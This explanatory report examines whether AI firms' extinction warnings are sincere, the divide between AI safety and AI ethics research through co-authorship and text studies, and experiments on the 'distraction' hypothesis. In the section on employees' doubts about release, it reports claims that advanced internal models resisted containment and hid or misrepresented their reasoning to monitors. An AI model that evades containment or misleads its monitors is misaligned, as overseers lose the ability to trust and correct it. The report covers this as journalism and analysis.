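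People who resign give up pay and influence, so their alarm is probably sincere. This counts against the idea that companies invented the fear for marketing, since researchers who work on the models would hardly believe the marketing. Their sincerity is also consistent with their complaint that executives who share the fear do not act on it. But resignations overstate the discontent, because satisfied employees have no reason to announce that they are satisfied.

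### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before those shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories wrote that Anthropic warns of AI that improves itself and escapes human control, "yet races to build it first". They accused the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, of quietly weakening its pledges, and of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety had organised the one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction, which Amodei signed.

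According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the center added in its announcement that Anthropic had presented self-improving AI to investors as a central advantage. It also cited the pause commitments that Anthropic dropped in February and said the company had lobbied to weaken safety bills. The changes Anthropic requested to SB 1047 support the lobbying charge, but its endorsement of SB 53 is evidence that this was not its general practice.

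The signatories had little in common. They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Soares, the AI ethics researcher Rumman Chowdhury, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. People could sign for opposite reasons. Soares thinks Anthropic's leaders are right about the danger but do too little about it, while an accelerationist can sign because he thinks the fear is a way of gaining power. Some signatories also compete with Anthropic, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. The statement is good evidence that Anthropic had lost the trust of people who once defended it, a split that *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) calls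 acrimonious. But the number of signatures does not help explain why the company behaves as it does.

Anthropic had already answered most of the charges. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October Amodei defended the company's strategy by listing nine decisions, including holding back its powerful Mythos model for four months and turning away companies under Chinese control. In his essay of 30 November, he added that, besides delaying its next model, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Such people are scarce, so this was probably a bigger sacrifice for the company than any of its public warnings.

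Amodei described the six-week delay as a sacrifice, yet Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Critics could cite the rise as an example of danger serving as advertising, but investors may have been reacting to weekend rumours that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of breaking encryption, or to the prospect of fewer accidents. With several possible causes, a one-day price change is weak evidence of the company's motives, though it does show that investors did not punish the company for the delay.

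Anthropic's pace is more awkward for Amodei. In early November METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) compared this with his September appeal to slow down. The comparison is a little unfair because most of the speed-up must have come before the appeal, but Anthropic had not slowed down on its own since then.

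### Employees' doubts about release

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in some tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders expected to find a solution, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

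OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

Claiming that a model is too powerful to sell is also excellent publicity, so sceptics have reason to distrust an executive who says it. These claims came from employees criticising their employers, and many of those employees presumably own shares. Mills could not let readers check what the models had done, however. The remedy under discussion might not cost the companies much either. If they keep their best models for themselves, they lose some sales but gain sole use of models that are the most capable researchers in the world, and of whatever those models produce. A company that feared its models escaping human control would have to restrict its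 own use of them too.

### How belief and interest can point the same way

Suppose that a founder thinks AI has a 20% chance of destroying humanity if he stays out of the race and a 19% chance if he joins and behaves more carefully than the others. If he is right, joining saves 80 million lives in expectation and may also make him a billionaire. He can sincerely believe his warnings and still benefit from them. But nobody can measure that one-point difference, and a man with billions at stake is badly placed to estimate it. If his company instead speeds up the race and raises the risk to 21%, joining causes 80 million deaths in expectation.

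Self-interest can therefore influence which version of a sincere belief a person finds convincing. Amodei argues that the chance of disaster from AI is not fixed but depends on how people build the technology. He may well be right, but this view also gives a careful company the strongest reason to exist. Competition also selects for such views, since people who concluded that nobody should build advanced AI do not run AI companies.

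Bristow and colleagues point out that many disagreements between AI ethics and AI safety, including over whether people who warn about uncontrollable AI are acting in good faith, come from different estimates of how likely such AI is. Someone who considers the danger absurd will naturally look for another motive behind the warnings, which someone who considers it obvious has no need to do.

The AlgorithmWatch argument predicts that companies will break their promises about present harms while they go on talking about the future. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026, which fits the prediction. But Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause, and OpenAI did not deliver the computing power it had promised for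 Superalignment, and both of those promises concerned extreme risk. Competition seems to weaken expensive promises of either kind.

Internal papers on lobbying would be better evidence of whether the companies' fear is sincere. If executives privately called extinction a useful subject for delaying rules on bias or copyright, critics would have evidence comparable to the tobacco industry's internal papers. It would be hard to keep calling the fear a tactic if the papers showed executives arguing for a binding law that their own lawyers and investors opposed. Courts and legislatures can obtain such papers, but so far the public has mostly seen those that helped one side or the other in Musk's lawsuit.

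The other useful evidence that a company believes its own warnings is a sacrifice that helps a rival. Anthropic says it will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January 2027. An extension would be much better evidence if OpenAI or Google had released a stronger model in the meantime.

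## Publication data and text studies of AI safety and AI ethics

In 2020, about one in 200 papers at ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics was mainly about AI safety. By 2025 it was about one in 16, and safety had overtaken ethics, according to *Whose Safety?*. Over those years, researchers in the two fields argued about where the fear of extinction came from and who was entitled to define "safety", while others denied that there were two sides. Several teams have since used papers from both fields to measure how far apart they are.

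### The critics' case

The most sweeping criticism comes from Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) after leaving Google in a dispute over a paper on language models, and Émile Torres, co-author of *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) attributes the desire to build AGI to seven overlapping movements whose initials form the acronym: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres traced the movements' values to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics and argued that its discriminatory attitudes survive among people building AGI. They said these people use the language of safety and "benefiting humanity" to "evade accountability".

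The link between existential risk and transhumanism is well documented, since Bostrom's early work combined the two. The link to eugenics is more contentious, and even if it is right, it concerns the values of some founders and does not settle whether a superintelligent machine would be dangerous. Gebru and Torres also recommended that researchers build systems for defined tasks, for which someone can write a safety protocol, instead of one system meant to do everything. That advice does not depend on their historical argument, and many people who fear human extinction would agree with it.

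The linguist Emily Bender attributes elites' preoccupation with extinction to their privilege. Bristow and colleagues cite her 2023 explanation that AI will probably not hurt these elites until it has hurt everybody else. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that AI's promoters and its doomsayers both overestimate the technology. That argument was harder to maintain by late 2026, when Anthropic's models were writing a growing share of the company's code.

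The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, made a narrower complaint in *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*. They noted that companies were reportedly investing in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from current systems. They accepted that advanced AI might be dangerous but thought the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate, and they wanted a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it. A safety researcher can accept this without changing her mind about extinction, because even a perfectly obedient AI could do great harm for a bad owner.

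### Replies from safety researchers

Bristow and colleagues collected safety researchers' replies to their critics. The researchers complain that critics often insult them, calling their concerns a fetish or a pseudo-religion, and rarely explain why uncontrollable AI is impossible. To someone who expects such AI, they say, working only on bias is like rearranging the deck chairs on the *Titanic*. Another reply is that the TESCREAL label lumps together distinct ideas, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people who advocate it believe. Gebru and Torres, who use the label, acknowledge that they are uncertain how far AI developers and researchers endorse the ideologies it covers.

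Some replies have made relations worse. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told CNN in 2023 that his concerns were different from Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Researchers who had documented false arrests or biased medical software heard this as a dismissal of people already harmed.

The two fields also tend to reflect different values. According to Bristow and colleagues, safety research mostly aims, on utilitarian grounds, to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics research gives priority to those who already bear the heaviest burdens. Two people could therefore agree on how likely every disaster is and still disagree about what to work on first.

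### More than two camps

In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow and colleagues describe the two camps as stereotypes that distort the debate. They object to calling discrimination a "near-term" problem, since it may persist for decades, and loss of control a "long-term" one, since it could happen within ten years. They also point out that longtermism is itself a position in ethics. People combine opinions in ways that fit neither label, for instance on whether developers should release models openly or whether AI companies have too much power. The two fields largely agree that companies neglect their responsibilities and need regulation. Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their references to protect individuals, so readers cannot check every complaint they attribute to each side.

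Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared three groups, using one text for each.

| Group | Text | Future if nothing changes | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *The Problem* (2025) | Superintelligence disempowers or kills everyone | An international "off switch" for AI development |
| Accelerationism | The investor Marc Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) | Abundance, unless regulators get in the way | Free markets and faster innovation |
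| Critical AI scholarship | DAIR, *Research Philosophy* (2022) | Technology that entrenches inequality | Research led by affected communities, and the right not to build |

They asked four questions of each text: what future it imagines, whom it expects to win and lose, what role it gives to science, and how much people can still change. They concluded that all three treat the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt that group's remedy. In their view, this narrows the choices policymakers consider, and governments would do better to adjust rules in response to observed results.

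"Determinism" seems too strong a word for this. A forecast that begins with "unless" leaves people a choice, and DAIR tells researchers that they can refuse to build a system. One text also cannot represent a group. For example, MIRI is at the pessimistic end of AI safety, whereas Anthropic wrote in a 2023 essay that safety might turn out to be easy. Oldenburg and Papyshev find similar assumptions in government policies but acknowledge that they do not know how such ideas reach policymakers.

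Andreessen, an accelerationist, treats fear of extinction and concern for ethics as parts of the same obstacle to progress, so from his position the rival fields of AI safety and AI ethics are allies. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) found a similar grouping in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, which combined 57 interviews with AI professionals and an analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. The main division in the moral debate they identified was between slowing AI down and speeding it up, and the reasons for caution included both bias and existential risk.

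Anthis and colleagues also suggest that a warning might backfire. People can retell "Superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" as just "superintelligence is coming", which excites investors. Their best example is Sam Altman's statement that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading advocate of slowing AI development, was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Anthis and colleagues did not measure how often warnings backfire in this way.

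### How keywords sort papers

The most detailed measurement of the divide is by Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They studied who writes papers with whom at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and selected the papers in four steps:

1. They collected 102,329 papers.
2. They drew up lists of 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one.
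3. A language model read each title and abstract and discarded papers on other subjects, which left 6,442.
4. They divided each paper's safety matches by its total matches. A score of 1 made it a "pure" safety paper, a score of 0 a pure ethics paper, and anything in between "mixed".

This method classified 2,874 papers as pure safety, 2,959 as pure ethics and 609 as mixed. The language model was a sensible addition, because in a test on hand-labelled papers the false positive rate was 41.3% for the safety terms and 56% for the ethics terms. But the model only filtered the papers. The score still depended on keywords, some of them very general, such as "testing" and "honesty" on the safety list and "copyright" on the ethics list. "AI transparency" is a safety term and "transparency" is an ethics term, so a paper with the longer phrase would presumably match both.

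The safety list also covers far more than existential risk. It includes robustness and interpretability (the study of how models work internally). The language model's instructions also included a method for reducing harmful chatbot output as an example of safety research. The study therefore measures the distance between two research vocabularies, and many people on the safety side may have no opinion about extinction.

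### What the 83.1% figure means

Roytburg and Miller next linked people who had written papers together. They left out anyone with only one paper in the collection, which reduced the number of authors from 20,690 to 4,564, and found that 83.1% of the links were between people in the same camp. Going by the other percentages they published, that share would have been about half if people had chosen co-authors without regard to camp.

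The paper describes the 83.1% as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", but its own definitions rule this out. An author's score combines the keywords from all of that author's papers, so co-authors share the keywords of their joint paper. If that paper contains a safety term, none of them can be a pure ethics author, and if it contains an ethics term, none can be a pure safety author. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can therefore never be co-authors, and links among pure authors would be 100% within one camp. The links between camps must involve mixed authors.

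There are many such authors. Of the 4,564, 1,233 matched only safety terms, 1,003 only ethics terms, and 2,328, or 51%, matched both. The published figures fit together if the calculation put everyone it counted into just two groups. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety authors' links were within safety and 68.2% of ethics authors' links were within ethics. For every 1,000 links within safety, this gives:

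- links between the camps: 1,000 × 26.5 ÷ 73.5 ≈ 361
- links within ethics: 361 × 68.2 ÷ 31.8 ≈ 773
- share within one camp: (1,000 + 773) ÷ (1,000 + 773 + 361) ≈ 83.1%

So the paper must have counted some authors who work in both fields as members of one camp, though it does not explain how it assigned them. The result is better evidence that people usually write with others who share their leaning than that they work in only one field.

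The method itself produces part of that tendency. If two people have each written two papers, one of them together, the joint paper supplies roughly half of each person's keywords and pulls both scores in the same direction. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random among authors, but shuffling also removes the similarity that comes from shared papers, so the check cannot distinguish it from a real preference for one's own field.

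The 51% figure has the opposite weakness, because a single ethics term in one abstract is enough to classify a safety researcher as "mixed". Many of these authors may never have tried to connect the two fields. Among all 20,690 authors, only 18.3% were mixed, mainly because most had one paper and so had fewer chances to match both lists.

### The few people in the middle

Roytburg and Miller write in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. The table behind that claim, however, covers authors rather than papers. It shows the share of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics authors that pass through the best-connected people.

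| Authors | Actual network | Same network, labels shuffled | Links rewired at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-connected 1% | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

Most chains would pass through the same small group even if the labels "safety" and "ethics" were shuffled. Many research networks depend on a few prolific people to connect their members, and the division between the fields adds only 1.7 percentage points to the larger figure. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the share of chains passing through the top 1% fell to zero after they removed the 100 best-connected authors, but the same happened with shuffled labels.

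The figures on co-authorship distance give better support for a gap, though a modest one. Five steps are enough to connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. But only 15.0% of pairs within ethics are that close. Two ethics researchers are slightly less likely to be close to each other than an ethics researcher and a safety researcher are, so ethics looks more like a loose collection of small groups than a single closed one.

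### What co-authorship cannot explain

Even complete co-authorship data would not explain why the two fields are separate. Researchers usually write with colleagues in their own department or company, and with people who use the same methods. A philosopher of law and an engineer who tests chatbots might never meet, whatever they think about extinction. To find out whether this divide is unusual, researchers would need to compare it with divides between other neighbouring fields, such as computer vision and language processing.

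The data also begin too late to show whether the idea of existential risk divided researchers, because by 2020 both fields already had their own origins, funders and meetings. A before-and-after comparison would need to go back at least to the early 2010s. Tracking whether individual researchers changed co-authors after taking a grant or a job would also help.

Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that co-authorship misses people who read and use each other's work. They also excluded preprints, papers that researchers post online before peer review. Leaving these out probably makes the two fields look less separate than they are, because many safety researchers publish on forums such as LessWrong and avoid academic conferences.

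### What the papers discuss

Researchers can engage with another field's arguments without writing papers with its members. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked for such engagement in 3,555 papers, including safety preprints. They had a language model score how directly each paper addressed the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. They then sorted the papers into four groups:

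- disengagement: 95.4%
- coexistence, in which a paper acknowledges the other field but keeps to its own: 72 papers
- critical bridging, which looks for shared problems without hiding disagreements: 59 papers
- radical confrontation, which tries to discredit the other side: 32 papers

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but they also apply the label to papers on technical problems that had no reason to mention the other field. The 95.4% figure therefore mostly measures specialisation. Fewer than 1% of the papers were confrontational, which suggests that the public quarrel is a poor guide to what most researchers write. Ethics papers were more likely to be confrontational, while safety papers were more likely to show coexistence or bridging. Researchers in both fields worried about opaque systems, irreproducible results and weak governance.

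*Whose Safety?* finds a sharper contrast in subject matter. It reports that 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Eight of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements. Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro, who wrote the study, stated in advance which results would contradict their expectations.

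The study's definitions account for some of the contrast. The study used a language model to assign each paper to one category, and defined ethics as research on harms such as discrimination and privacy loss. A paper on racist chatbot output would therefore usually count as ethics, which leaves fewer papers about race in the safety category. The sorting has less effect on another result, that only three of 254 papers focused on race described racial harm in the language of safety. Researchers who study racism evidently do not find that language useful, or do not think it is meant for them.

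Ethics research grew too, from 138 accepted papers in 2020 to 459 in 2025 at the three ethics conferences in the study. Safety research grew much faster, mostly at the large technical conferences.

### Who owns the word "safety"

Yudkowsky wants separate names for the project of "having AIs not kill everyone" and the project of having banks' AIs make fair loans. He told Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, that he suspected bias researchers of broadening the term "safety" to end work on extinction risk. Nelson, by contrast, said that academics and company teams had always used the term broadly, and that Britain's AI Safety Institute had tried to narrow it to technical problems with future systems.

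Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, contested the narrow meaning of "existential" during the Bletchley Park summit. She described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes and asked, "is that not existential for her?" Harris was using the word in its everyday sense, a threat to one person's life or identity, rather than in Bostrom's. Chen (2023) wrote in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* that many people applauded Harris for mentioning present harms, but that her speech still centred policy on "safe AI".

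Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, calls safety a "boundary object", something that lets groups cooperate without agreeing on a definition. Because the word is vague, Biden's 2023 executive order could cover both civil rights and biological weapons under the heading of safety. The disagreement returns when someone has to decide whether a particular model is safe. A model might meet the standards of California's SB 1047 but discriminate in ways the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights condemned, or satisfy the Blueprint but help someone cause mass casualties.

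Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, compare three definitions of the field:

- the Safety Conception, which includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI
- the Catastrophic Conception, which is exclusively or mainly about catastrophes from future systems
- the Engineering Conception, which includes only work that uses the methods of safety engineering

They observe that many researchers endorse the broad definition when asked but work as though the catastrophic one were true. They favour the broad definition as the one that best serves two purposes, explaining what existing safety research has in common and helping to reduce harm. The engineering definition would exclude Bostrom's arguments, which use no engineering methods, while the catastrophic definition sidelines research on bias and privacy. They argue that experts on those subjects should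 also have a voice when governments discuss safety.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini make a stronger case about who should be consulted than about how to organise the research. Yudkowsky's point that different problems need different methods still holds, since a government can consult both groups without pretending that they do the same work. The broad definition of safety also leaves out part of AI ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that questions about who may legitimately hold power, or what justice requires for people already harmed, are not mainly about reducing harm. Those questions could be overlooked if "safety" became the name for everything.

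### Whether "safety" displaced "ethics" in institutions

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a statistical study of OpenAI's articles and papers, found that "ethics" never served as an organising category, so "safety" did not displace an established language of ethics there. Mentions of "safety" were rare from 2016 to 2018 and became systematic later. The study also shows that word counts can mislead. Use of "policy" surged in 2017 and 2018, but mostly in the machine-learning sense of a rule by which a program chooses its actions, rather than in the sense of government policy.

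Albergotti reports that Google moved 90% of its Responsible Innovation Team, an AI ethics group, into Trust and Safety. But trust and safety teams at technology companies usually handle abuse and harmful content, so the move does not show that fear of extinction displaced ethics. A few developers also include ethical concerns in their safety documents. *Whose Safety?* notes that Nvidia's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes, although most frameworks have no threshold for such harm.

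After 2024, "safety", like "ethics" before it, fell out of favor as governments turned their attention to growth. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, describes a shift from debates about long-term safety and ethics to innovation and competition between countries. Britain and the United States then removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes.

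### Attempts to join the two fields

Some researchers have tried to connect AI safety and AI ethics by linking the harms of existing AI to existential risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) was an early attempt, presented at one of the main AI ethics conferences. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen borrowed Toby Ord's idea of a risk factor, something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons. They argued that AI could be a risk factor even without AGI, because existing systems could feed an arms race, strengthen surveillance or spread false information.

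In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) proposed a different route to existential catastrophe. Under the usual "decisive" hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt event, such as a superintelligence seizing control. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event and excludes a combination of events whose combined effect is bad. Under Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller harms build up and interact. Disinformation weakens trust, surveillance and job losses weaken political institutions, and cyberattacks strain the services people rely on. Eventually, an otherwise manageable shock sets off a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover.

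If she is right, an ethics researcher who reduces disinformation is also reducing existential risk, and researchers in the two fields compete less than they think. The idea resembles the third wave of existential risk research, which studied how small shocks become disasters in weak societies. Ethics researchers may not want to justify their work by its effect on extinction risk, since discrimination would be wrong even if civilisation were sure to survive it. Safety researchers can reply that societies have absorbed many combinations of crises, and that a misaligned superintelligence would leave no time to recover.

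The hypothesis is also hard to test. It depends on a critical threshold beyond which recovery is impossible. Kasirzadeh leaves that threshold for other work to set, suggesting that experts could use historical precedents and regular monitoring. Without a threshold, nobody can distinguish harms leading towards collapse from harms a society will survive. Regulators would also have to track damage across many systems at once, whereas California's law counts only the harm from a single incident.

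## Experiments, surveys and attention data on the distraction hypothesis

Critics of the talk about extinction often argue that it draws attention and money away from harm that AI already does through biased decisions, deepfakes and the loss of privacy. Researchers call this the distraction hypothesis. The editors of *Nature* put it forward in June 2023, and so did Timnit Gebru and Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta. The claim can also serve the interests of a company like Meta, which lobbied against laws on extreme risk.

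### Three versions of the claim

People who argue about distraction can mean quite different things by it:

- Individuals: a person who hears about existential risk worries less about present harms than she otherwise would.
- Public attention: extinction takes up news space, searches and conversation that would otherwise have gone to present harms.
- Institutions: funders, legislators and regulators give present harms less money, staff or time than they otherwise would.

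The word "otherwise" matters in all three. Suppose a foundation would have doubled its spending on algorithmic bias from $10 million to $20 million, but warnings about extinction persuade it to stop at $15 million. Its spending still rises by half, but research on bias gets $5 million less than it otherwise would have. Comparing figures from before and after the warnings therefore cannot show whether they caused distraction unless there is also an estimate of what would have happened without them. Experiments can provide that estimate for individuals, but they are much harder to run on foundations and parliaments.

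One version of the distraction hypothesis can be true while another is false. For example, voters may care about deepfakes as much as ever while their representatives spend the year on superintelligence.

### The argument step by step

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned the critics' articles and interviews into a formal argument:

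1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, lets companies frame the debate around future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from the harm AI causes today.

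They asked whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would lead to distraction.

| Supposed effect | Does it exist? | Did talk of existential risk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hype and investment | Yes, funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence; ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily |
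| Executives dominate policy debates | Partly; academics and campaigners are prominent too | Probably not; executives were already powerful | It could |
| Companies frame the debate around the future | Limited evidence | Companies seem to use other strategies | Somewhat, if they play down present harms |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | Recent laws suggest otherwise | No; California's governor vetoed SB 1047 | In principle |

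Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so the paper does not come from a neutral party. Its other six authors, however, are academics. The paper's case is strongest on investment, because ChatGPT attracted investors. Even on investment, Altman's remark about Yudkowsky's role in OpenAI's founding is some evidence that warnings can encourage people to build AI.

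The paper's answer on framing is less convincing. OpenAI's 2023 proposal for governing superintelligence, which largely exempted existing products, is close to what the critics describe. The paper's answer on legislation is partly out of date, because Governor Newsom signed SB 53 eight months after the paper appeared. But he had also signed bills on deepfakes, so California, at least, legislated on both.

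The hypothesis could be true even if this argument fails, because distraction could come about in other ways. For example, if an institution adopts the catastrophic definition of safety that Harding and Kirk-Giannini criticise, research on today's systems counts as safety research only if researchers can show that it reduces future catastrophes. Distraction could then occur without anyone intending it. Swoboda and colleagues themselves allow for some distraction, since removing biased and toxic material from training data may greatly reduce present harms while doing very little about existential risk.

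### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

The best evidence about individuals comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. Study 1, in February, had 3,000 participants from the United States. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 from the United States and 1,500 from Britain, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 from the United States.

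Hoes and Gilardi gave each of three groups five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risk, another about present harms and the third about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across topics. They registered 69 hypotheses before collecting the data, so they could not choose their predictions afterwards.

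Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, the likelihood of each outcome within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. With 69 tests and the usual cut-off of 0.05, chance would produce about three false positives, so the adjusted p-value sets a stricter standard.

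| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | under 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
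| Capability to cause present harms | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability to cause present harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | under 0.01 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

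The headlines made people more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. If the headlines had also distracted people from present harms, the ratings for those harms should have fallen. Six of the seven estimates for present harms are positive, though only one of those six is clearly different from zero after the adjustment. In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely.

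The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which is in the direction the hypothesis predicts. Perhaps deepfakes seem less significant to someone who has just read about human extinction. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 is just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, but the evidence is almost as strong as it would be at 0.049.

The fall did not recur in Study 3. Its published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as 0.42 is unlikely among its participants, but a small one is possible. The results of Studies 2 and 3 also differ by more than would usually happen by chance, so differences between the studies may have affected them. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British, while everyone in Study 3 was American. Each person rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind in Study 2 and all of the statements in Study 3.

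The questions also had weaknesses. After Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi realised that their capability question mixed up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, and their clearest results depend on that question. The impact question may be too blunt, because its scale stops at 10 and a person who gives deepfakes a 9 can rate human extinction at most one point higher. Participants in Study 3 rated the impact of existential and present harms as roughly equal, which is odd if they were picturing extinction.

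### Why headlines cannot settle the institutional claim

Participants in these experiments could give every harm the highest rating without having to choose between them. By contrast, a parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence cannot spend it on biased hiring software, and editors and grant-makers face similar limits. The claim about institutions concerns how people divide fixed amounts of time and money, and people can change that division without becoming less concerned about any of the harms.

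The experiments also measured people's reactions immediately after they read a few headlines. By 2024 even the control group had lived through a year of warnings about extinction. If those warnings had already changed what people thought about present harms, five more headlines might add very little.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the experiments count against a simple version of the hypothesis about individuals but leave open whether distraction affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems, a more cautious claim than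 the one in her paper's title.

A better test would be to give officials or grant panels a fixed budget, show half of them a briefing on existential risk, and compare how the two groups divide the money.

### Searches, followers and grants in 2022 and 2023

Swoboda and colleagues also rely on an analysis of what happened to AI ethics after the risk of extinction from AI became front-page news in spring 2023. Its author, who works in AI governance and is closer to the safety side than the ethics side, calls each piece of evidence in the analysis weak.

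The analysis used Google searches from January 2022 onwards for 14 topics, organisations and people associated with present harms. Searches for most of them rose after the warnings. Because a general boom in AI could explain the rise, the author built a model in which interest in AI as a whole affects both interest in existential risk and interest in each of the 14. The model estimates how much a rise in searches about existential risk raises or lowers searches for each of the 14. The effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much a series normally varies.

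| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in existential risk | 95% interval | Change after spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 | +0.5 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 | −0.1 |

For ten of the 14 search topics, the model found no effect distinguishable from zero. The estimated effect was positive for two topics and negative for the other two. One of the negative effects, a small one, was on searches for "AI ethics" itself, which counts against citing these data as proof that no distraction took place. Simple trends can also mislead, since searches for copyright rose a great deal even though the model suggests that attention to existential risk held them back.

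The model works only if nothing outside it affects both kinds of search, and the author admits this is not true. For instance, a lawsuit over training data could prompt people to look up copyright in a week when few were reading about extinction. That coincidence would look like distraction in the model's results.

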